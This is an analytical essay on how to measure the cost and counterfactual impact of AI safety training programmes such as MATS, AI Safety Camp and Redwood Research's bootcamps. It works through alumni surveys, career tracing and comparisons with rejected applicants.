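Paying participants less doesn't reduce the total cost to funders and participants combined. For winter 2023–24, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni. Over ten weeks of 40 hours, this would save funders $4,000 per fellow and cost each fellow the same amount. A funder can fairly count this as a saving, because the $4,000 can now go to other safety work, but someone adding up everyone's costs can't. Either approach is defensible if the assessor also uses it for the alternative.

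Kidd argued in the discussion of Arb's assessment that a MATS stipend is basically equivalent to a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, because fellows are in effect self-employed. If a fellow would otherwise have received an equal grant, the extra cost of MATS is the mentoring, staff and facilities.

Linda Linsefors, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, agreed that if most of MATS's budget goes on stipends, paying the same people with MATS's support looks simply better than paying them without it. Linsefors was less sure how MATS compares with funding researchers who live somewhere cheaper than London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Their living costs are lower, so the two options would no longer pay equal stipends.

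Fellows also produce research while they learn. If an assessor counts the whole stipend as a cost of training, this research belongs among the benefits. Leaving it out makes a fellowship look worse than a course that pays nothing and produces no research.

### Choosing the alternative

Comparing a programme with doing nothing is right only for resources that would otherwise have gone unused, such as a university building that stands empty in August. Almost any programme looks good by this comparison, even a bootcamp that spends $2 million and produces one extra researcher.

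For a funder, the best alternative is usually the weakest grant it would otherwise make. Suppose a fund can afford thirty grants of equal size and a fellowship costs as much as two of them. Paying for the fellowship means dropping the two least promising grants, so the fellowship has to do more good than those two. If the fund wouldn't otherwise spend the money this year, the alternative is a grant in a later year, which may be better or worse than the grants available now.

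Outside assessors can't see a fund's list of applications, and often compare programmes with paying researchers directly. The cost of a researcher varies widely. The Center for AI Safety compared its events with funding a scientist for one year at $500,000 and a doctoral student for five years at $250,000, or $50,000 a year. Arb roughly estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that a year of an existing researcher's work costs about $80,000. The Center for AI Safety assumed that both its researchers were ten times as able as the average in machine learning, but valued an hour of the doctoral student's work at a tenth of the scientist's. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which kind of researcher the assessor assumes the money would have funded, and how they value that researcher's work.

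Comparing a programme with another training programme makes sense when a funder has a fixed budget for training or when both programmes want the same mentors. The comparison works less well when one programme supplies the other with applicants. One person in the discussion of Arb's assessment described starting in alignment at AI Safety Camp, then attending MATS and getting a research grant. Moving the camp's money to MATS might have paid for another MATS place but lost this applicant.

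Organisers can nearly always compare a programme with a smaller version of itself. The Center for AI Safety modelled one of its workshops, then modelled the same workshop with $75,000 less in prize money. The cheaper version kept about 70% of the benefit for about a third of the cost. The original workshop could therefore be good value on average even though the last $75,000 added comparatively little benefit. Many of the model's inputs were guesses, but the same comparison is useful for any programme that could have taken fewer people or paid them less.

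If the organisers are researchers, they should also ask what research they would have done instead. This matters most when a research organisation runs a bootcamp, because the same few people have to teach it and do the organisation's main work. Professional organisers would more likely have run a different programme or worked at another organisation.

A mentor should compare mentoring with doing research, supervising colleagues or taking on a trainee outside any programme. Fellows may advance the mentor's own research, and Kidd said that several mentors, including the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, credited MATS with helping them learn to lead research. An assessor should subtract these gains from the value of what the mentor would otherwise have done.

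Someone assessing the whole programme has to combine the alternative uses of money, organisers and mentors into one scenario that could have happened. For example, the money might go to the fund's two weakest grants while the organisers return to research and the mentors to their own teams. But if one of the grants supports a beginner who needs three hours of supervision a week, a mentor who provides it can't also spend those hours on research.

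Some resources would not have gone to AI safety without the programme. If a government education budget pays for a bootcamp and would otherwise have paid for a web design course, the bootcamp takes no money from the field, though it may still use scarce mentors. Similarly, the field may lose a lot of safety work if an organiser would otherwise have joined a safety research team, but it loses none if they would have taken an unrelated job. Society still loses the web design course and the unrelated work, so the assessor has to say whether they are counting losses to the field or to everyone.

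### The dispute over $80,000 and $40,000

Arb Research compared two options for an organisation considering funding AI Safety Camp. The organisation could pay an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year, or spend about $40,000 to create a new one. Using its estimate that 5 to 10% of the camp's participants become researchers because of it, Arb had calculated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. Arb doesn't explain how it arrived at $40,000.

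Arb also found that the Long-Term Future Fund paid people an average of $53,000 a year to improve their own skills. Arb generously assumed that every grant created a researcher who would not otherwise have succeeded. The camp still cost less on both middle estimates, but not on the most pessimistic one.

Training a new researcher costs $40,000, and someone must then pay their salary, while funding an existing researcher for a year costs $80,000. Suppose the new researcher works for ten years at $80,000 a year. If the original funder pays the salary throughout, it spends $840,000 in total, or $84,000 per year of research, which is slightly more than an existing researcher costs. If a company or government pays the salary instead, the funder spends only $4,000 per year of research.

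Arb described research that others pay for as "free" to the original funder. It isn't necessarily free to the field, because it may displace other work. Arb tentatively concluded that creating new researchers was slightly better than funding a typical project, but said this depended on whether the field was short of researchers or money. Many research questions had no funded researcher working on them, but a shortage of either researchers or money could explain this.

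Kidd called the comparison between training and research funding a false equivalence if you can't have one without the other. Economists would then call the two complements, because each is worth more when there is more of the other. Suppose the field has 50 capable researchers and enough money to pay 60. Another $80,000 for salaries would have no one to pay, while a newly trained researcher could start work at once. If there is only enough money to pay 40, the extra $80,000 would buy a year of research, while the new researcher would join ten others waiting for a grant. In either case, a funder learns little from knowing that one option costs half as much as the other.

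Kidd believed that mentorship and training, rather than money, were generally the main limit on producing researchers. Even excellent engineers need help getting started in a field with few settled methods. Kidd expected MATS's money to have substantially less impact if it all went to independent researchers through the Long-Term Future Fund. Junior researchers would move to a research hub and email mentors in the hope of a reply, while organisations would struggle to grow even with extra money.

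Kidd runs MATS and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but gave some evidence for it. Many researchers with Long-Term Future Fund grants had also enrolled in MATS, which suggests that they wanted more than money. Of past MATS fellows, 63% had applied for funding to continue independently for at least four months after the programme, and 85% of those had received it. Funding was therefore fairly easy to get for people who had finished MATS, but the figures are weaker evidence about people who had not been through a selective programme.

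Sam Holton, who wrote the assessment with Misha Yagudin, accepted that programmes at different stages are complements and that their costs per researcher are hard to compare. Linsefors was less sure that mentorship was the main bottleneck, but pointed out that if Kidd was right, both MATS and AI Safety Camp should get more money. MATS has a small number of well-known mentors and organises everything around their limited time. AI Safety Camp accepts less experienced project leads, some still learning to lead, so it can find many more. Arb's $40,000 figure leaves out mentors' time, which is a much smaller omission for the camp than it would be for MATS.

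The discussion took place in January 2024, and the shortages may have changed since. Applications to MATS have grown rapidly, and in late 2025 it found a lack of supervisors. This suggests that newcomers are less scarce than in 2024 but supervisors are still hard to find, so a funder should be wary of paying for training that produces only more juniors.

A commenter called Rocket corrected a different part of Arb's argument. Arb had written that if the funder goes on to support the new researcher, the benefit depends on how much better their project is than the next most valuable one. Rocket replied that the funder can usually still support that next project, and that the new one instead displaces the weakest project that would otherwise have been funded.

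Suppose a fund can afford six projects, which cost the same and are worth 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. If a new researcher proposes an equally expensive project worth 10, the fund drops the one worth 4 and gains 6. Comparing the new project with the next best would give a gain of only 1. Holton agreed that the comparison should be with the dropped project and said that this was the intended meaning. The correction favours training whenever its graduates are much better than the weakest people a fund supports. If they are only about as good, funding them adds almost nothing, however cheap the training was.

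### Redwood Research's bootcamps

Redwood Research started in 2021 and soon began running training programmes alongside its research. By early 2023 it had received just over $21 million, about $14 million for its own operations and $7 million for running Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. It had between 6 and 15 research staff over this period, so time spent on teaching seriously reduced the time available for research.

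Redwood Research's first programme was the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, a three-week course in the winter of 2021–22. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, says it aimed about equally to help people do safety research at Redwood, do it elsewhere, and do other useful work. About 70% of the motivation was to help people already interested in AI safety get jobs and do them better. The rest was to attract people less likely to work on it.

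Shlegeris remembers about 40 participants in the first round, but Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* (2022), written within months of that round, gives 28. Redwood planned for 40 participants in the second round, for which it paid for their travel, housing and food, and for teaching assistants' salaries.

Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round of MLAB, and a fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't have taken a job immediately. Six hires were a substantial return for such a small organisation, though it might have found some of the same people by advertising. About ten people had left Redwood by early 2023, many in layoffs, so hiring isn't proof of lasting value. Shlegeris thinks perhaps most MLAB participants now work on AI safety,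 but accepts that many would have done so anyway.

The second programme was the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), in the winter of 2022–23. Mechanistic interpretability traces a model's behaviour to particular internal parts. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) invited 30 to 50 people to Berkeley for at least a month, with pay, housing and travel. After a week of training, participants would work in small groups to explain behaviours of small language models. Redwood Research gave three reasons for the programme: the research itself, training and hiring, and practice at running large collaborative projects.

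The announcement contains something close to an advance forecast. Shlegeris expected the research to be worth the money and "probably even the time cost of the organizers", but saw strong reasons for doubt because large groups don't usually make progress this way. REMIX was therefore run partly to train people and gain experience. Shlegeris also worried that researchers were choosing behaviours because they were easy to explain, and that further examples might become less useful after about ten more projects.

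#### The critics and the replies

In 2023 a group of critics argued that Redwood had produced too little research for its funding. They estimated that as much as 25 to 30% of its spending had gone on scaling up projects, including REMIX, before it had a research plan it was confident in. If they meant Redwood's own $14 million, that is up to about $4 million. REMIX was only one example of this spending, so the figure is not an estimate of what the bootcamps cost. The critics also reported that many REMIX projects had failed for lack of mentoring. Redwood had at most 15 researchers and planned for at least 30 participants, or at least two per researcher.

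Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed that its most important mistake had been trying to grow too quickly. Two people at Open Philanthropy, its main funder, had warned about this several times. At the time, Thomas had worried that waiting for a clearer plan would slow learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute.

The critics conceded that rapid growth had been easier to defend before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Until then, many people believed that AI safety had more money than good projects. FTX's charitable fund had promised Redwood $6.6 million, which never arrived. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, after Redwood had announced REMIX and two days before applications closed. The opportunity cost of Redwood's money therefore rose sharply between the decision to run REMIX and the programme's start, and an assessment that judges the decision by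 what was known at the time should use the lower figure.

One reader objected that Redwood's critics had compared its output with cheaper work by other researchers without showing what else its money could have bought. The critics then named two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, and two academic groups that they thought could use more funding. Another reader replied that Open Philanthropy would not have given these groups much more if Redwood had never existed, because it already had more money than it knew how to spend. If so, Redwood's grants took little money from other safety research, and an assessor should count the cash cost of its bootcamps as lower than the amount budgeted.

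That reply leaves out grant-makers' time. A third reader pointed out that Redwood had used a lot of it. An Open Philanthropy grant-maker confirmed that time was short and said a list of promising academics had waited for months, at first because applications from groups hit by FTX's collapse took up the whole working day. Grant-makers' time should therefore count among the resources used, particularly for a programme that needs close attention from its funder.

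The strongest evidence for the bootcamps came from ARC Evals, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. A staff member wrote that Redwood's community-building was ARC Evals' largest single source of hires, with three employees and two people on work trials. The staff member disclosed close friendships with people at Redwood, and the count includes people who had applied to or worked at Redwood as well as those from MLAB and REMIX. It is unclear how many of them ARC Evals would have found anyway. Still, the hires were a useful result that the critics' comparison of research papers left out. Another former participant praised MLAB's quality but thought it might have distracted Redwood from its main work.

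#### Losing confidence in the research topic

By the time REMIX was running, its organisers were having doubts about mechanistic interpretability. Redwood had developed causal scrubbing, a method that scores how well an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour, and explanations that researchers had thought were good scored poorly. Shlegeris remembers wondering during a week's break in REMIX, in about December 2022, whether the subject deserved so much effort. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

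The difference matters when judging the decision by what the organisers knew at the time. If Greenblatt's memory is right, they began the programme with much less confidence in its research than the October announcement expressed. But they could not have considered the doubts when deciding to run the programme if their views changed only during the break. Both men were speaking about three years later, and hindsight could easily have made the doubts seem older or stronger than they were. The announcement is better evidence of what they thought in October, although it was written to attract applicants. It called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent AI takeover, and also included Shlegeris's reservations.

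In the podcast, Shlegeris says that Redwood should basically not have done interpretability at all, and should instead have thought harder about how AI would develop and what the plan for making it safe should be. This criticism applies to Redwood's whole research programme, including REMIX. Without REMIX, the staff who ran it would probably have continued their own interpretability research for at least a few more months, and that research would have lost value for the same reason. What they gave up to run REMIX was therefore worth less than it appeared in October 2022.

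It is fairer to compare REMIX with a smaller version of itself than with a research programme the organisers came to prefer later. Redwood could have invited ten or fifteen people, given each more supervision and kept more of its staff's time for research. It knew enough to consider this, because its funder's staff had warned about growing too fast and Shlegeris had already doubted whether a large group would work well. The case against REMIX at its actual size is therefore fairly strong. MLAB is easier to defend, because it took only three weeks and taught general machine-learning skills that stayed useful after Redwood changed its mind about interpretability.

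## Estimating the effect from alumni surveys and career records

After choosing an alternative, the assessor has to estimate what participants would have done if the programme had not run. The two cheapest methods are to survey alumni and to trace their careers through public records. Public records show what nearly everyone did but not why, while a survey collects people's own explanations but only from those who reply.

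### Asking alumni

The assessor starts by listing everyone who began the programme, including dropouts, so that each percentage has a clear denominator. The assessor then asks each person what they do now and how likely they think it is that they would be doing equally useful work if the programme had never run. A probability is more informative than a yes or no. If ten alumni work in AI safety and each gives a 70% chance of having got there anyway, the programme added about three people to the field.

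In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, so there were about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control (limiting the harm a model could do even if its aims were bad), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The two groups together made up 78% of respondents, or 56 people.

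The 85 or so alumni who didn't reply could change the 78% figure a lot. The true share would be 36% if none of them worked in the field and 90% if all of them did. It is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

People who reply late to a survey may resemble those who never reply, so an assessor can learn something by comparing late answers with early ones. A correction to the MATS report gives a small example. The report's statistics include one person working on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful rather than safer. Two more alumni gave that answer in September 2024, too late to be counted. MATS points out that several other people also replied late, so adding only these two would be misleading.

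Some percentages in the survey apply to only part of the sample. MATS reports that 64% accepted a job offer, but this counts only people who had got past a first round of interviews and gave details. Only 54% of respondents had got that far, so the figure represents at most 25 people, or about 16% of all alumni. Many of the others were doctoral students or independent researchers who may not have wanted a job.

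In the survey's best-known result, 78% of respondents thought their publications had "possibly" or "probably" depended on MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% is presumably a share of that group, or about 38 people. The size of the effect depends on how many chose each word. If all 38 chose "probably", and that means a 75% chance, MATS was responsible for about 29 people's publications. If they all chose "possibly", and that means 25%, the number is about 10. An assessor should count the two answers separately, or ask respondents for a probability instead.

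Even a confident "probably" can suggest a larger effect than MATS had. A paper on a mentor's topic, written with people the fellow met at MATS, could hardly have existed without the programme, but the same fellow might have written a different paper elsewhere. The survey question doesn't cover that possibility. Respondents were more modest about other effects. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication much better, and 24% said it had appeared at least a month sooner because of MATS.

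Alumni may also overstate the programme's effect because they feel grateful, want it to keep its funding, or need a reference from a mentor. Hindsight bias could instead lead successful researchers to see their careers as inevitable and give the programme too little credit. Gratitude is probably the stronger influence when the programme itself sends out the survey. An outside assessor who promises confidentiality should get franker answers.

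Asking directly about harm also helps, and MATS did this. One respondent called the experience slightly negative overall because it had made them feel they didn't belong in the AI safety community. Another had gone into technical research because of MATS and wasn't sure this was a good thing.

In the MATS survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. An evaluation specialist who audited AI safety training programmes in 2026 thought this was possibly the survey's most significant finding, because people that motivated would probably have gone into alignment research anyway. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and reporting the result as its own effect. That suspicion is reasonable, but someone might also be willing to work unpaid because they can't find a good mentor any other way, in which case MATS would have made a large difference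 to them.

#### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis covers the 106 replies from MATS's fourth and later cohorts, but gives no response rate. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results are best treated as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

The results need checking. The cohort figures add up to 101 of the 106 respondents (95%) at AI safety organisations, but the written summary gives a range of "50–80%+". The figures also place 86 people (81%) at frontier AI companies. A safety team inside such a company could count in both categories, but 81% still looks far too high. According to the summary, alumni credited connections and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but skills had the most mentions (32), followed by the CV (30), connections (24) and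 a mentor's reference (21).

The publication figures are easier to believe. About 77% of respondents from the earlier cohorts had published something since MATS, compared with 36% from the two most recent. The newest alumni had less time to publish, so the gap doesn't show that MATS was getting worse. To compare cohorts fairly, an assessor would survey each one at the same interval after it finished.

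### Tracing careers from public records

To trace careers, an assessor first writes down what will count as success, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the programme. They then look up each participant's jobs and publications from before and after the programme in sources such as LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Ideally, two people who don't work for the programme classify each career separately and compare their answers, because it is often unclear whether a job counts as AI safety.

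Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the largest exercise of this kind, covering more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships. It found that 80% now work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The figure could be wrong by several percentage points, because Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and subjective judgement to decide who counted.

The 80% is close to the 78% in the first MATS survey, even though Clay's figure didn't depend on people replying. This slightly eases the worry that non-response biased the survey, although the two figures cover different programmes and dates. The 80% is weak evidence of what the fellowships achieved, because they choose people who are already heading for AI safety, and many of those people would have entered the field without a fellowship. Clay called the counterfactual "The Golden Egg" and publicly asked someone to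 estimate what proportion of fellows would have entered the field anyway. The 2026 auditor found no sign that anyone had done so.

Public records also miss some people. Alumni in government may not describe their work online, and a search for publications will overlook engineers, managers and policy staff. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons, in which participants and job applicants agree to share their information. It could make tracing careers much easier.

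### AI Safety Camp, assessed both ways

Arb Research used both methods for its assessment of AI Safety Camp, published in January 2024. It sent a survey to participants in every camp and received 24 replies from 249 people, about 10%. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment work. Eight more said it had nudged them, but that they were already heading that way.

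With so few replies, each one changes the result by four percentage points. Arb gives the number of "pivotal" replies as four in one place and five in another. One of these respondents was Gavin Leech, who co-founded Arb. In its assessment, Arb discloses that its directors had attended the camp. It says Sam Holton investigated independently, but the camp's organisers and both directors could comment on a draft.

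To avoid relying on the survey, Arb also researched 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. These camps were long enough ago for careers to have developed, and all three were online, which made them easier to compare. Of the 101 participants, 67 had written about AI or AI safety, counting forum posts, and 48 had a publication. A programme that wanted to impress could have reported only that two thirds of its alumni write about AI.

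Arb instead looked for people who had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards, not counting their camp project or any work that followed from it. This reduced the number to 21. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed course. Arb considered Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, typical of the eight.

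The last step could be wrong in either direction. Some of the eight may have decided on a career in AI safety before they applied, since the camp attracts people who are already interested. But some of the 13 people Arb removed may have been experienced researchers whom the camp persuaded to change subject. Arb also assumed that the camp did nothing for established researchers. A search for publications would also miss anyone who went into engineering or policy.

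#### From 1.6% to 20.8%

These counts give conversion rates from 1.6% to 20.8%, and both ends of that range rest on assumptions that are probably false. The lowest rate is the four "pivotal" replies divided by all 249 participants, which assumes that the camp converted none of the 225 people who didn't answer. The highest is the 21 new authors divided by 101, which assumes that none of the 21 would have published without the camp.

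Arb thought 7.9%, or eight out of 101, was the most reasonable figure, and settled on a range of 5 to 10%. It was 70% confident that the figure for a future camp run the same way would fall within that range. That is probably too confident. With only 101 people, chance alone gives a 70% range of about 6 to 11%, even if Arb classified everyone correctly. Arb's range is about as wide, so it leaves almost no room for mistakes about who changed course because of the camp.

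Arb estimated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher from the 5 to 10% rate, about 100 participants a year and the organisers' proposed budgets. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates.

| How the rate was reached | Conversion rate | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 a year | Cost per new researcher at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pivotal" replies, with everyone else counted as not converted | 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |
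| Bottom of Arb's chosen range | 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Traced participants who plausibly changed course | 7.9% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| Top of Arb's chosen range | 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| "Pivotal" replies among those who answered | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Traced participants who first published after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |

Within Arb's chosen range, the budget affects the cost per new researcher more than the conversion rate does, because the higher budget is five times the lower one and the higher rate is only twice the lower. Across all the methods, the rate varies thirteenfold and the cost per new researcher runs from $2,900 to $187,500. The later request for $126,000 narrows that range a little. If it pays for 150 participants and 5 to 10% of them convert, each new researcher costs $8,400 to $16,800.

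The old rate may not apply to new camps. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the assessment, objected that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants for Arb to judge them as one programme. Holton had the same concern, which was one reason for tracing only the three online camps. Leech, who had received encouragement at the camp, agreed that the estimate probably doesn't generalise and guessed that such encouragement would work 20 times better in person.

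#### What Arb did not measure

Arb declined to judge the quality of the research during the camp or afterwards. Holton and Yagudin explained that it is often unclear how much a piece of work improves safety and how much it makes AI more capable. They counted publications instead, which they acknowledged was a flawed substitute. They also left out any effect on how hard people work, how productive they are, or how well the field matches researchers to projects. Kidd thought it was a mistake to omit the camp's role in developing people who can lead research.

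Holton replied that Arb had generally treated effects as negligible if it couldn't model or measure them well, to keep the estimate conservative. Leaving out benefits does make the estimate more conservative, but Arb also assumed that there were no harms, which makes it more generous.

Some of the other results are useful but hard to interpret. Of 20 respondents who answered a question about job applications, 14 had listed their camp project on an application, but only two believed it had been crucial to getting a grant or a job. Projects that grew out of the camps raised about $600,000 in outside grants. The organisers also list dozens of jobs that alumni later held, but don't say how many depended on the camp.

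Holton had expected to find that nearly everyone was already on a path to AI safety, and was surprised by how many had clearly changed direction. Holton started out sceptical and could see the individual cases, so the assessment is good evidence that the camp led some people to change direction, though it is weak evidence of how many.

### Introductory courses and short bootcamps

The problem is harder for introductory courses, which have thousands of alumni and take each person only a few dozen hours. BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and advertises that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months. It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many people the percentage covers. That could be at least 2,500 people in impactful roles if the percentage covers all of BlueDot's more than 10,000 alumni, or it might be a few dozen if it covers only those who answered a survey.

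The claim also describes where graduates are, not how many credit the course. Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they already care about the subject, so its organisers will never know which later steps it caused. This is too pessimistic if "know" means "estimate". BlueDot could ask graduates in impactful roles how likely they would have been to reach those roles without the course, and publish their answers next to the 25% figure.

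In 2026, after reading the audit of training programmes, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had originally written for a funding application. It reported its survey's response rate and tried to estimate the results for people who hadn't replied. It also gave a cost per outcome that included overheads, such as central staff, as well as the direct cost of each bootcamp. ML4Good had chosen its measures of success before surveying alumni, but not before the bootcamps took place.

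An assessor's assumption about people who don't answer a survey can more than double the estimated cost per outcome. Suppose a bootcamp organisation trains 240 people for €360,000, which is about what ML4Good's twelve bootcamps would cost at €30,000 each. A hundred of them answer a survey, and 20 say they moved into AI safety because of the bootcamp. If the other 140 moved at the same rate, the estimate is 48 people at €7,500 each. If none of the 140 did, the estimate is 20 people at €18,000 each.

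The assessor can do better by looking up the careers of those who didn't reply. Say that 50 of the 100 respondents work in AI safety, and that public records show 35 of the 140 non-respondents do too. Of those 50 respondents, 20 (40%) credit the bootcamp. Applying the same 40% to the 35 adds 14 people, for a total of 34 at about €10,600 each. This still assumes that people who ignored the survey would have credited the bootcamp as often as those who answered it, and they might well have done so less often.

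The best remedy for non-response is to get more replies. ML4Good asks applicants to commit to completing surveys after the bootcamp, which costs almost nothing. A programme could also pick 20 non-respondents at random and pay them to answer, which would show how different they are from the people who had already replied.

### What 17 programmes publish

The 2026 audit covered 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. Its author, who had no connection to any of them, used AI to search for and extract published results, then checked every figure against the original web page.

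Only two of the 17 programmes published a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only two gave caveats about method next to their main figure. One published a fully loaded cost per outcome. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began, and none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. The programmes that mentioned the counterfactual had estimated it only by asking participants.

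Fixing the measures in advance prevents organisers from choosing whichever result looks best. AI Safety Camp could have accurately reported 66%, 48%, 21% or 8% as the headline figure from its alumni data. If organisers commit beforehand to reporting, for example, the share of participants in full-time safety work after 18 months, readers know that they didn't choose that measure because it gave a high figure.

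The auditor also found that some of the most impressive claims came with the least explanation. LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship, stated only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy, reported 70% (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. MATS and ARENA, which publish full reports, gave more modest figures and discussed their limitations. Several programmes contradicted themselves between pages, which the auditor attributed to outdated figures rather than to dishonesty.

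Programmes with more money tended to publish fewer details. AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suggested that the camp did so because it had struggled to raise money and needed to persuade donors, while better-funded programmes had little reason to pay for an assessment. If so, the pattern suggests that the richer programmes' funders weren't asking them to publish evidence, but it isn't evidence that those programmes work less well.

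### Analyses that funders keep private

Kidd's main reply was that the evidence is better than it looks from outside. Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail without publishing the results, and Kidd expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. Kidd also doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better. Most of the benefit of AI safety work is a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the near term, and short-term measures may be badly misleading. Researchers disagree about whether some of the field's best-known methods have made AI safer. Kidd thought judging such questions takes technical and strategic knowledge, and that Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who have it.

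Several commenters disagreed. One was surprised to see anyone question the value of independent analysis, and thought AI safety organisations tend to believe the usual rules don't apply to them. The same commenter argued that choosing between grants differs from measuring what a programme caused. GiveWell, for instance, recommends grants but relies on specialists to measure the effects of the treatments it funds. Another commenter replied that knowing a lot about AI safety doesn't make someone good at impact analysis, and that any assessment needs clear criteria from the start, however complicated they are.

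Kidd clarified that an independent analysis by a capable team would obviously be better, and supported the idea of a GiveWell for AI safety. It would be hard to staff, because funders were already struggling to hire. Kidd would have paid for one, but thought it would be a conflict of interest for MATS to fund its own assessor.

Coefficient Giving's private analyses may be excellent and could justify its own decisions, but they don't help applicants choosing between fellowships, smaller donors, or organisers who want to learn from another programme's mistakes. Outsiders also can't find errors in them the way they could in the figures in the 2025 MATS analysis. One commenter asked Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. Another worried that revealing how it makes decisions might distort them, presumably because applicants would aim for whatever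 it measures. Publishing the calculations after a grant has ended would reduce that risk.

One sceptic thought that programmes at this stage shouldn't spend any money on measuring impact, and should instead pick a short-term measure of performance and hire a talented manager to improve it. This assumes that the programmes work, and the choice of measure could do damage. If a manager's pay depended on how many participants had safety jobs at the end, the easiest way to raise the number would be to admit people who already had offers, like the six in ARENA's 2026 cohort.

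Kidd also defended MATS with results from its first alumni survey, including the 78% and Marius Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. Hobbhahn's statement is more persuasive than the percentage because it concerns a specific organisation and comes from one of its founders. But AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two Apollo founders among their alumni, so a founder's account of one programme may leave out what other programmes contributed. A commenter with experience in global health praised the surveys but ranked them among the weakest forms of evidence, and urged MATS to follow up with the applicants it had rejected.

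## Comparing participants with applicants who were turned away

Rejected applicants' careers are better evidence of what participants would have done without a programme than alumni's own guesses. Rejected applicants wanted the same training at the same time, then looked for work in the same job market without it. If 75% of a fellowship's participants work in AI safety 18 months later, its effect looks large if the figure for similar rejected applicants is 30%, and small if it is 70%. None of the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit had published such a comparison, though according to the auditor they all score applicants and keep their contact details.

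Trials in other fields give reason to distrust participants' own estimates. In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox used data from a randomised trial of job training under the US Job Training Partnership Act. Participants' ratings of the programme were unrelated to the effects the researchers estimated from the trial, but they rose with the amount of help people had received and how well they were doing afterwards. Participants seem to have credited the programme with whatever had gone well since, and a successful MATS alumnus could easily do the same.

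Mentoring workshops for women in political science had a similar result. Almost everyone who attended thought the workshop was useful. But the organisers had chosen participants at random from 191 applicants, and two to seven years later the people offered a place had not published more or won more grants than those turned away. The only clear benefit was a stronger sense of belonging in the profession after two years.

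### Why a plain comparison misleads

An assessor can't measure a programme's effect just by comparing all participants with all rejected applicants, because programmes reject people for reasons that also affect their careers. If a fellowship picks the best tenth of its applicants, its alumni will be more successful than the people it rejected, even if the fellowship teaches nothing.

Cain, Bell and colleagues (1993), in *Using Data on Applicants to Training Programs to Measure the Program's Effect*, measured the error that comes from comparing participants with rejected applicants. They studied a 1980s programme that trained American women on welfare to care for infirm elderly people at home. Staff screened out applicants they considered unsuitable, then randomly assigned the rest to the training or to a control group. In 1988, participants earned $4,626 on average, the controls $3,896 and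 the rejected applicants $3,376. Participants therefore earned $730 more than the controls but $1,250 more than the rejected applicants, so a comparison with the rejected applicants alone would have overstated the programme's benefit by about 70%.

Adjusting for differences in background, the usual statistical remedy, did not help here. The rejects earned $520 less than the controls before any adjustment, and $560 less after the researchers allowed for education, age, work history, past earnings and other characteristics. When they also allowed for the staff's ranking of each applicant's suitability, the gap fell to $300. Staff had evidently noticed something that wasn't in the other data. The ranking had only four levels and was missing for more than a third of the rejects, so a finer and more complete one might have narrowed the gap further. A fellowship that deletes its admission scores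 after each round loses some of its best data for judging its own effect.

### Near-miss comparison

A near-miss comparison reduces the problem by using only applicants close to the borderline. Before seeing any results, the assessor chooses and publishes an outcome that outsiders can check, such as full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and the size of the borderline group, such as the last ten people accepted and the first ten rejected in each cohort. The assessor then checks that the two groups were similar when they applied, in areas such as research experience or earlier publications. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in looks up everyone's career, using the same sources for both groups. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the estimated effect.

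Suppose the assessor does this for eight cohorts and has 80 borderline applicants who were accepted and 80 who were rejected. If 60 of those accepted (75%) and 44 of those rejected (55%) now work in AI safety, a place raised a borderline applicant's chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points. The programme therefore added one person to the field for every five places it gave to borderline applicants.

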